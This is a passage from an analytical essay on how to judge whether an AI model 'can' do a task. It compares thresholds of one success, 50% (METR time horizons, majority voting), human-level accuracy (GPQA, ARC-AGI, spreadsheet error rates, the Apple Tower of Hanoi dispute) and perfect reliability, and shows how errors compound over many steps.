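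Epoch AI then made further attempts with the same model, using larger budgets and varying set-ups. It reports solutions to five problems across all attempts. The last column of the table adds the exact 95% interval for the success rate on each problem. These intervals are only a rough guide because the attempts were not identical.

| Problem | Attempts that solved it | Cost of each solution | 95% interval |
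|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 7–93% |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 54–100% |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 40–100% |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 1–91% |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 1–91% |

The single-success view is most convincing for Problems 548 and 571. The model failed twice on each, so by a standard that requires success half the time, it can't solve them. But it also produced proofs of both that Lean accepted, and mathematicians need only one proof of a theorem.

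Failed attempts still cost money. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution in the benchmark run at about $10,000, since an attempt costs $300 and about 3% succeed. All attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems. The 14 successful attempts account for less than $5,000 of that, and the rest went on failures, including 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems. Those failures don't show that the model can't solve these 56 problems, because three failures in three attempts, which is about the average for them, are compatible with a true success rate of up to 71%.

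Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's own page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them through OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. In September, Adamczewski and Bloom had complained that developers usually announce solutions without saying how many problems they tried, leaving "a numerator without a denominator". Someone who asks only for one success can say that a system can solve a given problem without knowing how many were tried, but a mathematician deciding whether to spend $300 on another problem needs that number.

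## The view that succeeding half the time is enough

Some people say that a model can do a task if it succeeds at least half the time, not just once in several attempts. There are two arguments for this threshold. One is that a majority vote over many attempts tends towards the right answer if the model succeeds more than half the time. The other comes from METR, a research organisation that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, and is that testers need less data to find the point where a model succeeds half the time than to find any other point. METR usually reports its best-known measure, a model's time horizon, at a success rate of 50%.

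### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as choosing which of four files is likely to contain a password, take a person a few seconds, while others take a working day or more.

METR first pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and times them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average in which one very slow person counts for less than in the ordinary kind. Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and an attempt counts as a success if it reaches the score set for people. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to each model's results:

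success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

Here *t* is the length of the task, and *h* and β are the values that best fit the results. When *t* equals *h*, the success rate is one half whatever the value of β, so *h* is the 50% horizon. β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. For OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the paper, *h* was about 110 minutes.

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate *p*. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) states the formula as

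horizon at rate *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β).

People fail at these tasks too. In its largest task collection, METR kept 286 successful runs out of about 460 attempts, leaving out failures and runs with problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools. Kwa and colleagues left out failures partly because they would have needed far more runs to work out how each task's success rate depends on the time spent. They also thought many failures had causes that don't apply to models. Some people lacked the expertise or got bored, and the pay scheme rewarded giving up early and moving on to an easier task.

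David Rein, who co-wrote the paper, grants that a competent person's failure is some evidence that the task is hard. In an interview with Filan (2026), *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, he mentions survival analysis as an alternative. Medical researchers use it for patients whose outcome they don't yet know. Here, it would treat a failure after three hours as a sign that the task takes longer than three hours. He thinks this would require more people to attempt each task.

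Leaving out people's failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are, which understates the models' horizons. The effect is largest for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the people succeeded.

### Why the midpoint needs the least data

Suppose a tester wants to find the task length at which a model succeeds at rate *p*, and gives it *n* different tasks of about that length. The observed success rate has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). To convert this into an error in the length, the tester divides by the steepness of the curve at that point, which is β*p*(1 − *p*) when length is on a logarithmic scale. The result is

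standard error of the log length = 1 / (β × √(*n* × *p*(1 − *p*))).

The product *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 at a success rate of 50%, 0.16 at 80% and 0.0099 at 99%. For the same precision, the tester therefore needs about 1.6 times as many tasks at 80% as at 50%, and 25 times as many at 99%. The curve is almost flat near the top, so a small error in the success rate becomes a large error in the task length. The calculation assumes that the tester already knows β, but in practice the tester has to estimate it from the data too.

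Faulty tasks also make high success rates hard to measure. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) points out that if faults limit every model's score to 98%, every model's 99% horizon would be zero. The same faults barely affect the 50% horizon, because a model that scores 50% with 2% of the tasks broken would score 51% without them. The post estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. At that success rate, 300 tasks would produce only about three failures. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, adds that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time.

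Psychologists have long used the midpoint in a similar way when designing tests for people. In item response theory, a person of ability η answers a question of difficulty α correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(η − α))).

A question's difficulty is the ability at which someone has an even chance of answering it correctly. Psychologists usually estimate abilities and difficulties together from the answers. Kwa and colleagues instead measure a task's difficulty by how long people need to complete it, so a model's ability is also in minutes. They also give each model its own β, whereas the usual theory gives one to each question.

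In item response theory, the midpoint marks a position on a scale. An examiner who knows that a pupil has an even chance of correctly answering questions of a certain difficulty still has to decide whether to pass the pupil. METR doesn't treat 50% as a pass mark either. *Time horizon limitations* warns that a 50% horizon of some number of hours doesn't mean people can hand over all shorter tasks to AI, since some are only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more. The argument from measurement is a good reason to report the 50% point, but not to say that a model can do any task it completes half the time.

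Kwa and colleagues come closer to claiming that succeeding half the time is enough when they discuss danger. They say they cannot rule out that a system able to do month-long tasks, even with 50% reliability, could transform society or cause a catastrophe. But a 30% success rate might also be alarming enough.

### From 50% to 80%

On its original set of tasks, METR measured a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The model's 80% horizon was 27 minutes. If success half the time is enough, one could say that the model can do software tasks that take people nearly five hours, rather than about half an hour at an 80% standard.

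The longer figure is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR has since measured stronger models and warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

How much should a horizon shrink when the threshold rises? Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple answer. Suppose that a long task is a chain of steps, that the model has to get every step right, and that its chance of failing is the same for each minute of work a human would need. If it gets through one hour's worth with probability *s*, it gets through two with probability *s*², and through *t* hours with probability *s*^*t*. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, and the 50% horizon *h* is the model's half-life:

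success rate = (1/2)^(*t*/*h*).

To find the horizon at rate *p*, set the success rate equal to *p* and take logarithms, which gives

horizon at rate *p* = *h* × ln(*p*) / ln(1/2).

The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon *h*, or about a third. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of *h*, the 99% horizon about a seventieth, and the 99.9% horizon about a seven-hundredth. Three tasks in a row, each with an 80% chance of success, have a 51% chance of all succeeding, so it makes sense that the 50% horizon is about three times the 80% one.

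Under Ord's model, an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work, because a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work means only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. When Ord compared his curve with METR's by eye, it fitted about as well, with one adjustable number instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model in the data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio is about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough to the predicted third given the noise. He took the good fit as indirect evidence that the agents of the time were bad at recovering from their own mistakes.

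For Opus 4.5 the ratio is far from a third. The table compares Ord's curve, which has a half-life of 4 hours 49 minutes, to the logistic curve that passes through both of METR's figures.

| Success rate | Horizon on the logistic curve | Horizon with a constant chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52 hours | 11 hours |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes | 93 minutes |
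| 90% | 7 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds | 4 minutes |

On Ord's curve, Opus 4.5 should succeed at 94% of 27-minute tasks, compared with 80% on METR's. The figures in the bottom row are calculated from the curves, not measured. They show how far two curves that agree at 50% can differ at 99%, which is a good reason not to use either curve to estimate a 99% horizon.

One explanation for the mismatch is that the chance of failing falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) describes later analyses that allowed for this by replacing *t*/*h* with a power of *t*. The best power for leading models was between 0.6 and 0.9, whereas it is 1 in Ord's model. With those powers, the 80% horizon would be between 15% and 28% of the 50% horizon, which is still a larger share than for Opus 4.5. Ord concluded in 2026 that AI agents probably don't have a constant failure rate.

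But the same pattern appears if the chance of failing per minute is constant within each task and higher for some tasks than for others. Suppose a model has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks and 300 hours on the other half. Its 50% horizon is then about 3.5 hours and its 80% horizon about 22 minutes, so the second is again about a tenth of the first. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* argues that a horizon curve alone can't distinguish the two explanations, and that testers have to run the same task repeatedly.

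The shape of METR's curve may also partly explain the 27 minutes. Because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, success on very long tasks can flatten it and so lower the 80% horizon, even if the model does no worse on short ones. *Time horizon limitations* acknowledges this and calls the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought". Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve. They found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. If so, a slight change in a model's estimated ability can move a horizon within that range, such as the 27-minute one, from one end to the other.

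If *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) is right, the choice of threshold matters even more for ordinary office work. They had people with relevant job experience rate AI output on text-based tasks from many occupations, and counted an output as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. By their estimate, the best models of late 2025 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person a week, and 70% of the time on tasks that take an hour. On average over all the models they tested, making a task ten times longer lowers a success rate of 60% only to about 52%. Because success rates fall so slowly as tasks get longer, a person who requires 50% success and a person who requires 70% will give very different answers about how long a task AI can do, even if they largely agree on how well it does any particular task.

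### Majority voting

The argument from voting doesn't depend on METR's method. Suppose someone asks a model the same yes-or-no question 25 times and takes the more common answer. That answer, given at least 13 times, is right about 85% of the time if each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 15% of the time if each has a 40% chance. By Condorcet's jury theorem, as the number of attempts grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches 100% if the success rate is above one half and zero if it is below.

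Half matters as a threshold because a model that succeeds more often than that can be made reliable by running it repeatedly and taking the majority answer. This may take many attempts, since at a success rate of 51% the majority answer is right 85% of the time only after about 2,700 attempts. Someone who accepts one success in ten needs some other way to find the right answer among the wrong ones.

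For voting to help, the attempts have to be independent. If one faulty summary of a document goes into all 25 attempts, they will tend to make the same mistake, and the vote adds little. The answers also have to be comparable. Counting how many attempts answered "17" is easy, but 25 attempts at repairing a large program will probably produce 25 different repairs. Someone could run the repaired programs and compare what they do, but would first have to choose the inputs. The 50% figure is best known from METR's horizons, and most of the long tasks behind them have answers that are hard to compare, so voting is hardest to use there.

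The success rate has to be above one half on the individual item, which is the condition people most easily miss. An average above one half across many items doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a model solves half of the items every time and the other half 20% of the time, for an average of 60%. If the wrong attempts agree with one another, a vote over 25 attempts gets the first half right and almost always gets the second half wrong, so the average falls to about 50%.

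METR's results for GPT-5 give some evidence of how a 50% success rate is spread across tasks. The model's 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded on every attempt (normally six per task) for about a third of the tasks, failed on every attempt for about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Voting could therefore change the results mainly on the mixed third. If half of those tasks have a success rate of 60% and the other half 40%, a vote over 25 attempts changes these rates to 85% and 15%, but the average stays at 50%.

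However, the rate doesn't always have to exceed one half. When there are many possible wrong answers and the model's mistakes are scattered among them, the right answer can be the most common one at a success rate of 40% or less. Whether it is depends on how often the model gives its most frequent wrong answer, which can't be determined from the success rate alone. If 20 of 25 attempts agree, the model is consistent on this question, but the answer they share may be wrong.

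### The objection that half is not reliable

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart of time horizons, and many people online reacted with alarm. Marcus pointed out that the chart is based on a 50% success rate, "Not 100 or 99 or even 90". He wrote that the main problem with generative AI has been reliability, and that the graph "does not address reliable performance". He developed his criticism in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*.

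This criticism is right about how people read the chart. Someone who hears that a model has a 16-hour horizon may well assume they can trust it with two days of work, and nothing in METR's method supports that. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025) made a related point a year earlier. The best models then had horizons of about an hour, and most emails take less time than that to write, yet people were still writing their own emails. Ho blamed this partly on reliability, since many real tasks need a success rate of 95% or more. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% had cut the best model's horizon to a quarter, and extending the same curve to 99% would cut it to about a hundredth, which is less than a minute. He noted that METR considers such extrapolations unreliable.

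METR agrees with much of this. It replies that the data can't support a 99% horizon, and that the main finding is how fast horizons grow, which was nearly the same at 80% as at 50%. It expects a similar trend at higher success rates. That is a reasonable guess, but the evidence for it only goes up to 80%. The 80% and 50% horizons also come from the same two-parameter curve, so their trends are not independent.

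Marcus's objection is weaker against someone who wants to save work and can check the result. Suppose a task takes a person *T* hours, checking the model's attempt takes *c* hours, and the person does the whole task if the attempt fails. The expected time is *c* + (1 − *p*)*T*, which is less than *T* whenever *p* is greater than *c*/*T*. A success rate just above 10% saves time if checking takes a tenth as long as doing the task, but even 70% is too low if checking takes three quarters as long. Half is therefore a sensible minimum only when checking takes half as long as doing the task. The calculation also leaves out the harm from mistakes that the checker misses. METR says that working out how much time a model saves would require measuring how long people spend on prompting, waiting and checking.

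### Passing the tests and finishing the work

A success rate also depends on what counts as success. In August 2025, METR published a small study that compared automatic tests with human review. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues (requests for a repair or a new feature) from two large open-source software projects. Each issue had taken the projects' own maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent did not see the tests the maintainers had written for their own solutions.

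The agent's code passed all of those tests in 38% of attempts, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 issues by hand, and judged that none could be merged into the project without changes. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had problems with formatting or similar conventions. One also had an error in its core function that the tests did not detect.

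None of the 15 attempts was mergeable, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 0% to 22% for the agent's success rate on these issues, clearly below one half. The four attempts that passed the tests are too few to show how often passing code can be merged, because zero out of four is compatible with a true rate of up to 60%.

This result raises a different problem for the 50% view than Marcus did. Raising the threshold from 50% to 99% would not solve it, because an agent could pass the tests every time and still hand in work that the maintainers would reject. METR itself concluded that automatic scoring overestimates what models can do on real software work, and the horizon tasks all use automatic scoring. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues from METR's own data that the headline figures should have been lower. Kwa and colleagues split their longer tasks by how "messy" they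 were, counting features such as unclear goals or a changing environment. No model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half.

METR gives several reasons for caution about the August result. Both projects have unusually high standards for documentation and testing. METR also put little effort into improving the agent's performance, and better prompts or tools might have fixed some of the omissions. The 38% pass rate was close to what the model's one-hour horizon would suggest for issues of this length, so the horizon was a fairly good predictor of the part of the work that tests can measure.

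METR also estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to finish an attempt that had passed the tests, a third of the time the maintainers had taken to do the whole job. By that estimate, the agent had saved a good deal of work, although none of these attempts was finished. METR calls the estimate very rough, and the people who made it were not the maintainers. In METR's earlier randomised trial, from which the 18 issues came, experienced developers worked more slowly when they were allowed to use AI.

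## The view that the model must be as accurate as people

Many people think a model can do a task if it succeeds at least as often as people do on the same items. They reason that a maintainer who rejects a model's code also rejects some code from human programmers, and nobody concludes that those programmers can't program.

This view is close to how we already use the word "can". An accountant who sometimes gets a sum wrong can still add, so it seems unfair to require perfection from a model. A fixed threshold of 50% doesn't match our use of the word either, because it is far too low for adding and may be too high for finding new proofs. LDJ, a pseudonymous commenter who extended METR's time horizons to higher success rates, asked readers not to assume that AI must succeed 99% of the time to reach human level. On some of the tasks, people may succeed less than 90% or even 80% of the time.

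The comparison also suits an employer who wants to know whether a model can take over a worker's job. If the model fails no more often than the worker, and its failures do no more harm, the quality of the work doesn't suffer. But the employer also cares about cost. Suppose a worker handles 98% of insurance claims correctly at $20 each, and a model handles 95% correctly at $1 each. If a mistake costs $500, the average claim costs $30 with the worker and $26 with the model, so the model is the better choice despite being less accurate. If a mistake costs $1,000, the averages are $40 with the worker and $51 with the model, so the worker is the better choice.

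### How often people fail

People make mistakes even in simple work they know well. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) puts the usual error rate at 1% to 5% for simple but nontrivial actions, such as doing a calculation or writing a line of code. In 14 laboratory studies, 967 people built spreadsheets on their own and made errors in 3.9% of the cells on average. Panko's online collection of such studies lists an error rate of about 1.5% for multiplying five-digit numbers.

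By that last figure, a model that multiplies as accurately as people is right 98.5% of the time. A tester would need about 200 correct answers in a row to support a claim that a model is more accurate than people, and the human figure is also only an estimate.

The human standard drops quickly as tasks get longer. If each cell has a 3.9% chance of being wrong and the final figure depends on 100 cells, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.961^100, or about 2%. This assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them, but inspections of real spreadsheets also find that most contain errors. Panko lists studies in which inspectors spent several days on each spreadsheet and found errors in 94% of the 85 they examined. Few users would be happy with a model whose spreadsheets contained errors nine times out of ten, even though it would be as accurate as people.

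People are even worse at finding mistakes than at avoiding them. A person checking a program alone finds 20% to 40% of its errors, and in nine experiments with spreadsheets, people found an average of 60%. A model that matched the spreadsheet average would still miss two errors in five. People checking a model's work would also miss many of its mistakes.

The standard also depends on who does the work and in what conditions. According to a table that Panko takes from Swain and Guttman (1983), moderately high stress multiplies the normal error rate on tasks that involve diagnosis and decisions by five for an experienced worker and by ten for someone with less than six months' experience. If the normal error rate is 2%, the human success rate could be 98%, 90% or 80%.

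### Experts on GPQA Diamond

On harder tasks, the choice of people matters even more. GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written so that searching the web doesn't help much. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts who had or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting questions they later recognised as flawed. It reports a score of 34% for skilled people from outside the field, who spent more than half an hour on average searching the web. Random guessing would score 25%.

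Most reports about models use GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of 198 questions. *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) labels its "high accuracy" threshold "human-level performance" and gives 65% as the experts' score on this subset, but that score comes from the full GPQA set. The subset includes only questions that both experts who checked them answered correctly, so those experts scored 100% on it. This doesn't show that experts in general would get every question right, because some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

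OpenAI therefore needed new people for a fair comparison. In *Learning to reason with LLMs*, OpenAI says that it recruited experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions, and that its model o1 did better than they did. A press report quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1* gives the scores as just under 70% for the experts and 78% for o1. On the same 198 questions, o1 therefore exceeded the human standard if OpenAI's recruits set it, but fell well below it if the experts who had checked the questions did.

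The gap between 70% and 78% is also uncertain. If each of the 198 questions had one human answer, chance could just about produce a difference of eight points. The human score also depends on who answers which questions. Someone who is right 90% of the time in their own field and 34% of the time in the other two averages 53% over an equal mix of all three. A laboratory that wants advice on chemistry would ask a chemist, so it should compare the model with chemists on the chemistry questions. OpenAI cautioned against concluding that o1 was more capable than someone with a PhD.

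### Four human scores on one test

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles that need no specialist knowledge. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to one or more new grids. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, tested candidate puzzles on 407 members of the public and kept those that enough people could solve. Their results include four figures that could count as the human score.

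| Human score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 62% | Share of all attempts that succeeded, including attempts at puzzles that were later left out |
| 66% | Share of attempts that succeeded on the final puzzles |
| 75% | Share of attempts that succeeded on the final puzzles, with results grouped by puzzle |
| 100% | Share of final puzzles that at least two people solved |

A model that solved 70% of the puzzles, with one attempt at each, would be better than people according to the first two rows and worse according to the last two. The 100% is the wrong comparison for such a model because it measures what a group can do, much as pass@k measures what a model can do in several attempts. Between two and ten people attempted each puzzle. If five people each have a 66% chance of solving a puzzle, at least two of them will solve it 95% of the time. Chollet and colleagues then reached 100% by dropping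 every puzzle that fewer than two people had solved. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces the next test in the series, still describes the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles as having "100% solvability".

The lower figures may underestimate people's accuracy. Chollet and colleagues counted every viewing of a puzzle that lasted more than five seconds as an attempt, so a participant who glanced at a puzzle for six seconds and moved on was scored as failing it.

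In May 2025, the best models solved 3% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, far below any of the human scores. Models have improved a lot since then. In ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the test-taker has to work out the rules and goal of unfamiliar game-like environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of the levels. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes this as effectively reaching human parity. A typical participant would beat the median on only about half of the levels, so by this measure the model did much better than a typical person.

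However, the result depends heavily on the software around the model. Astra scored 62.7% with the set-up that ARC Prize uses to compare all models, and 99.9% with one that let it keep its earlier reasoning and compress long conversations. Anyone comparing Astra with people therefore has to choose a set-up as well as a group of people.

### Ten people and ten runs

Even if the group of people is well chosen, people and a model can have the same average success rate and still differ greatly. Suppose ten people each attempt a puzzle once and six solve it, and a model solves it in six of ten runs. Both have an observed success rate of 60%. But perhaps six people would solve such a puzzle every time and the other four never would, while each of the model's runs has a 60% chance of success.

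The table shows three groups of ten people, with each group averaging a true success rate of 60%. It gives the expected share of people with each result if everyone makes two independent attempts, and the share who would succeed ten times in a row.

| Group | Two successes | One success | No success | Ten out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six people always succeed, four never do | 60% | 0% | 40% | 60% |
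| Five people succeed 90% of the time, five 30% | 45% | 30% | 25% | 17% |
| All ten people succeed 60% of the time | 36% | 48% | 16% | 0.6% |

A model with a true success rate of 60% on this puzzle behaves like the people in the bottom row. If each person makes only one attempt, nobody can tell which row the group belongs to. The reason is that the variance of a single result from a randomly chosen person splits into two parts:

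*P*(1 − *P*) = τ² + *w*.

Here *P* is the average success rate, and τ² and *w* mean the same as in the formula for items and attempts, with people in place of items. With *P* at 60%, the left side is 0.24 in every row. This is all variation between people in the top row and all randomness within people in the bottom row. In the middle row, τ² is 0.09 and *w* is 0.15.

Testing each person a second time is enough to estimate the split, because the expected share of people with one success and one failure is 2*w*. If all ten people had a true rate of 60%, the chance that none of them had a mixed result would be about 0.1%. Repeated testing is harder with people than with models, because a person remembers the solution and so needs a new puzzle of the same kind and difficulty for the second attempt. The tester can start a model afresh on the same puzzle as often as needed.

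Which row real people resemble probably depends on the task. Someone who has never studied organic chemistry will fail most questions about it however often they try, so much of the variation in GPQA scores is probably between people. In multiplication, nearly everyone who knows the method gets most answers right and occasionally slips, which is closer to the bottom row. Spreadsheet errors seem to be of both kinds, since someone who has misunderstood a calculation will probably repeat the mistake but may not repeat a typing error. In one experiment that Panko describes, 45% of the errors were errors of logic, 23% were mechanical, such as typing errors, and 31% were omissions.

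On ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues found that accuracy varied considerably among participants, so some people are better at these puzzles than others. But an average over different puzzles doesn't show whether a person who solved one would solve a similar one next time.

The difference matters when someone chooses between a person and a model. An employer can give all ten people a trial and hire the six who pass, and the staff's success rate is then 100%. The employer can't pick out the model's successful runs in advance, because each new run has the same 60% chance of success. A model that is as accurate as the average person may therefore be much less accurate than the person who would do the job.

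The comparison can also favour the model. If a program can check the answers perfectly, ten runs of a model that succeeds 60% of the time will almost certainly include a correct answer, while four of the people in the top group will never produce one. The model may also be very useful for helping those four, who can't do the task at all.

### What a human score should come with

Readers can interpret a human score only if the report explains how the testers got it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, includes a checklist for this. Developers should state how many people took part, their qualifications and how the testers recruited them. They should also describe the resources people could use and any differences from the model's test. If the human score is neither an average nor the same measure as the model's score, they should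 justify the choice. Developers without a human baseline should explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible.

Under these rules, anyone who compares a model's single attempts at ARC-AGI-2 with the 100% that groups of people achieved should explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against the standard and found that they included many of the recommended details inconsistently and left out a few altogether.

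Pay can affect a human score as much as ability does. Participants in the ARC-AGI-2 study received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. A solved puzzle typically took about two minutes, so someone who took ten minutes to solve a hard one could have earned about $20 more by solving easier ones. Like METR's timed participants, they often had good reason to move on, but each puzzle they left counted as a failure. Paying more for hard puzzles might have raised the human score without changing participants' ability.

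People's success rate also depends on their instructions. In the discussion of LDJ's chart, another commenter suggested that METR test experts after telling them to focus on reliability. People who check every step will work more slowly and probably make fewer mistakes, so the same person can set two different standards. If a model is meant to replace careful work, it is fairer to compare it with people who were told to work carefully.

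The choice of participants matters more for some tests than for others. On GPQA, experts score 65% and non-experts 34%. On ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues found no clear relation between performance and participants' occupation, mathematical background or programming experience. A tester could therefore recruit almost anyone for the ARC puzzles, but would have to choose participants for GPQA carefully. Participants in the ARC study also completed a short tutorial on the interface before starting, which models may not get.

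### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which set off a long argument about whether human failures excuse those of models. They tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, on four puzzles whose size they could vary. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles that number.

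The researchers collected 25 attempts from each model at each puzzle size. In all four puzzles, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the leading models at the time, solved the Tower of Hanoi almost every time with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but almost never with eight, which takes 255. Models that were given a method for solving the puzzle still failed at about the same size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

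Critics of the Apple paper replied that people fail at such puzzles too. Marcus, in *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, welcomed the paper but called this a weakness in its argument, and agreed that many people get the eight-disk version wrong. He also wrote that a bright and patient seven-year-old can solve the puzzle with practice. He gave no measured scores for either claim, and the main part of the paper compares the models with one another, not with people.

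Panko's error rates give a rough idea of how people might do. If a person makes a mistake on 1% of moves and never corrects one, the chance of getting all 255 moves right is 0.99^255, or about 8%. People's true success rate could be much higher, since moving a disk is simpler than writing a line of a program, and a person with real pegs can see a mistake and undo it. The models had to write down a list of moves without a board, so a fair human baseline would come from people doing the same.

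But even if people slip often enough to fail at the eight-disk puzzle, occasional slips can't explain the models' results. Marcus read the paper's chart as showing that Claude solved the seven-disk puzzle, which takes 127 moves, a little less than 80% of the time. If its chance of a mistake were the same on every move, a rate of 80% with seven disks would imply about 64% with eight, but its actual rate was close to zero.

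Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued instead that the models failed because they can write only a limited amount of text and sometimes stop before they reach the limit. When someone else repeated the experiment, a model wrote that the pattern continued but that it would stop there to avoid making the answer too long. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution instead of the full list of moves, and they nearly always succeeded with 15 disks, although he ran only a few trials. The full list would have had 32,767 moves, and many people who understand the puzzle would also refuse to write that out.

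This explanation is less convincing at eight disks. Lawsen estimates that a move takes about ten tokens (the fragments in which a model writes), so 255 moves take about 2,550, and the models could write up to 64,000. He accepts that accuracy collapsed well before the limit and suggests that the models stopped writing before they had to. Counting how many failed answers were unfinished and how many contained a wrong move would test this. Shojaee and colleagues do report wrong moves. Oddly, Claude made its first mistake within 50 moves with twelve disks, but only after more than 100 with ten.

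Lawsen's strongest point is that some versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, are impossible. In this puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under certain restrictions. There is no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet Shojaee and colleagues counted the models' answers at those sizes as failures. A human baseline would probably have exposed the error, because nobody would have solved those versions. Chollet and colleagues keep impossible puzzles out of their test by requiring that two people solve each one. The models' failures on smaller versions of River Crossing still count, however, and Claude failed even with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

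In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus dismissed Lawsen's comment as "an error-ridden joke". Lawsen had credited the model Claude Opus with most of the writing and corrected an error in one of the calculations, but neither fact affects the objection about River Crossing.

Iman Mirzadeh, one of the lead researchers on the Apple paper, told Marcus that they were not claiming that people have no limits. He was struck that the models did no better when they were given the method and only needed to follow it, and he took this as a sign that the models' process was not logical. If people with the same written method, working without a board, also failed suddenly at some size, the models' failure would be much weaker evidence that they reason differently from people.

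Marcus answered that we should expect machines to do better than people. Calculators don't make arithmetic errors, and an ordinary computer program solves the Tower of Hanoi perfectly. He added that people often fail because they run out of memory, which shouldn't happen to a model with gigabytes of it.

This answer replaces the human standard with the best tool for the task. That is reasonable for the Tower of Hanoi, because anyone who needed a solution would use an ordinary program rather than hire a person. But no such program can review a contract, and a client who doesn't use a model will probably hire a lawyer, who also makes mistakes.

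## The view that the model must succeed every time

Some people say that a language model can do a task only if it succeeds every time. One argument for this is practical: a model working unattended has nobody to catch its mistakes, and a low failure rate on each step becomes a high one over a long job. Another is that someone who has learned to add can add any two numbers, so a model that gets a few easy sums wrong may never have learned the rule. An airline that wants a model to change bookings needs only the practical argument, because it only cares whether the bookings are right.

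### How errors compound

Suppose a job has twenty steps, and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If a single wrong step ruins the job, the chance of finishing it correctly is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The table gives the same calculation for other rates and lengths.

| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
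| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

To finish the twenty-step job 95% of the time, the agent would have to get each step right about 99.7% of the time.

The calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that the agent never repairs a mistake. A real agent may notice that a step failed and try again. It may also build on an early mistake, which makes later steps more likely to fail.

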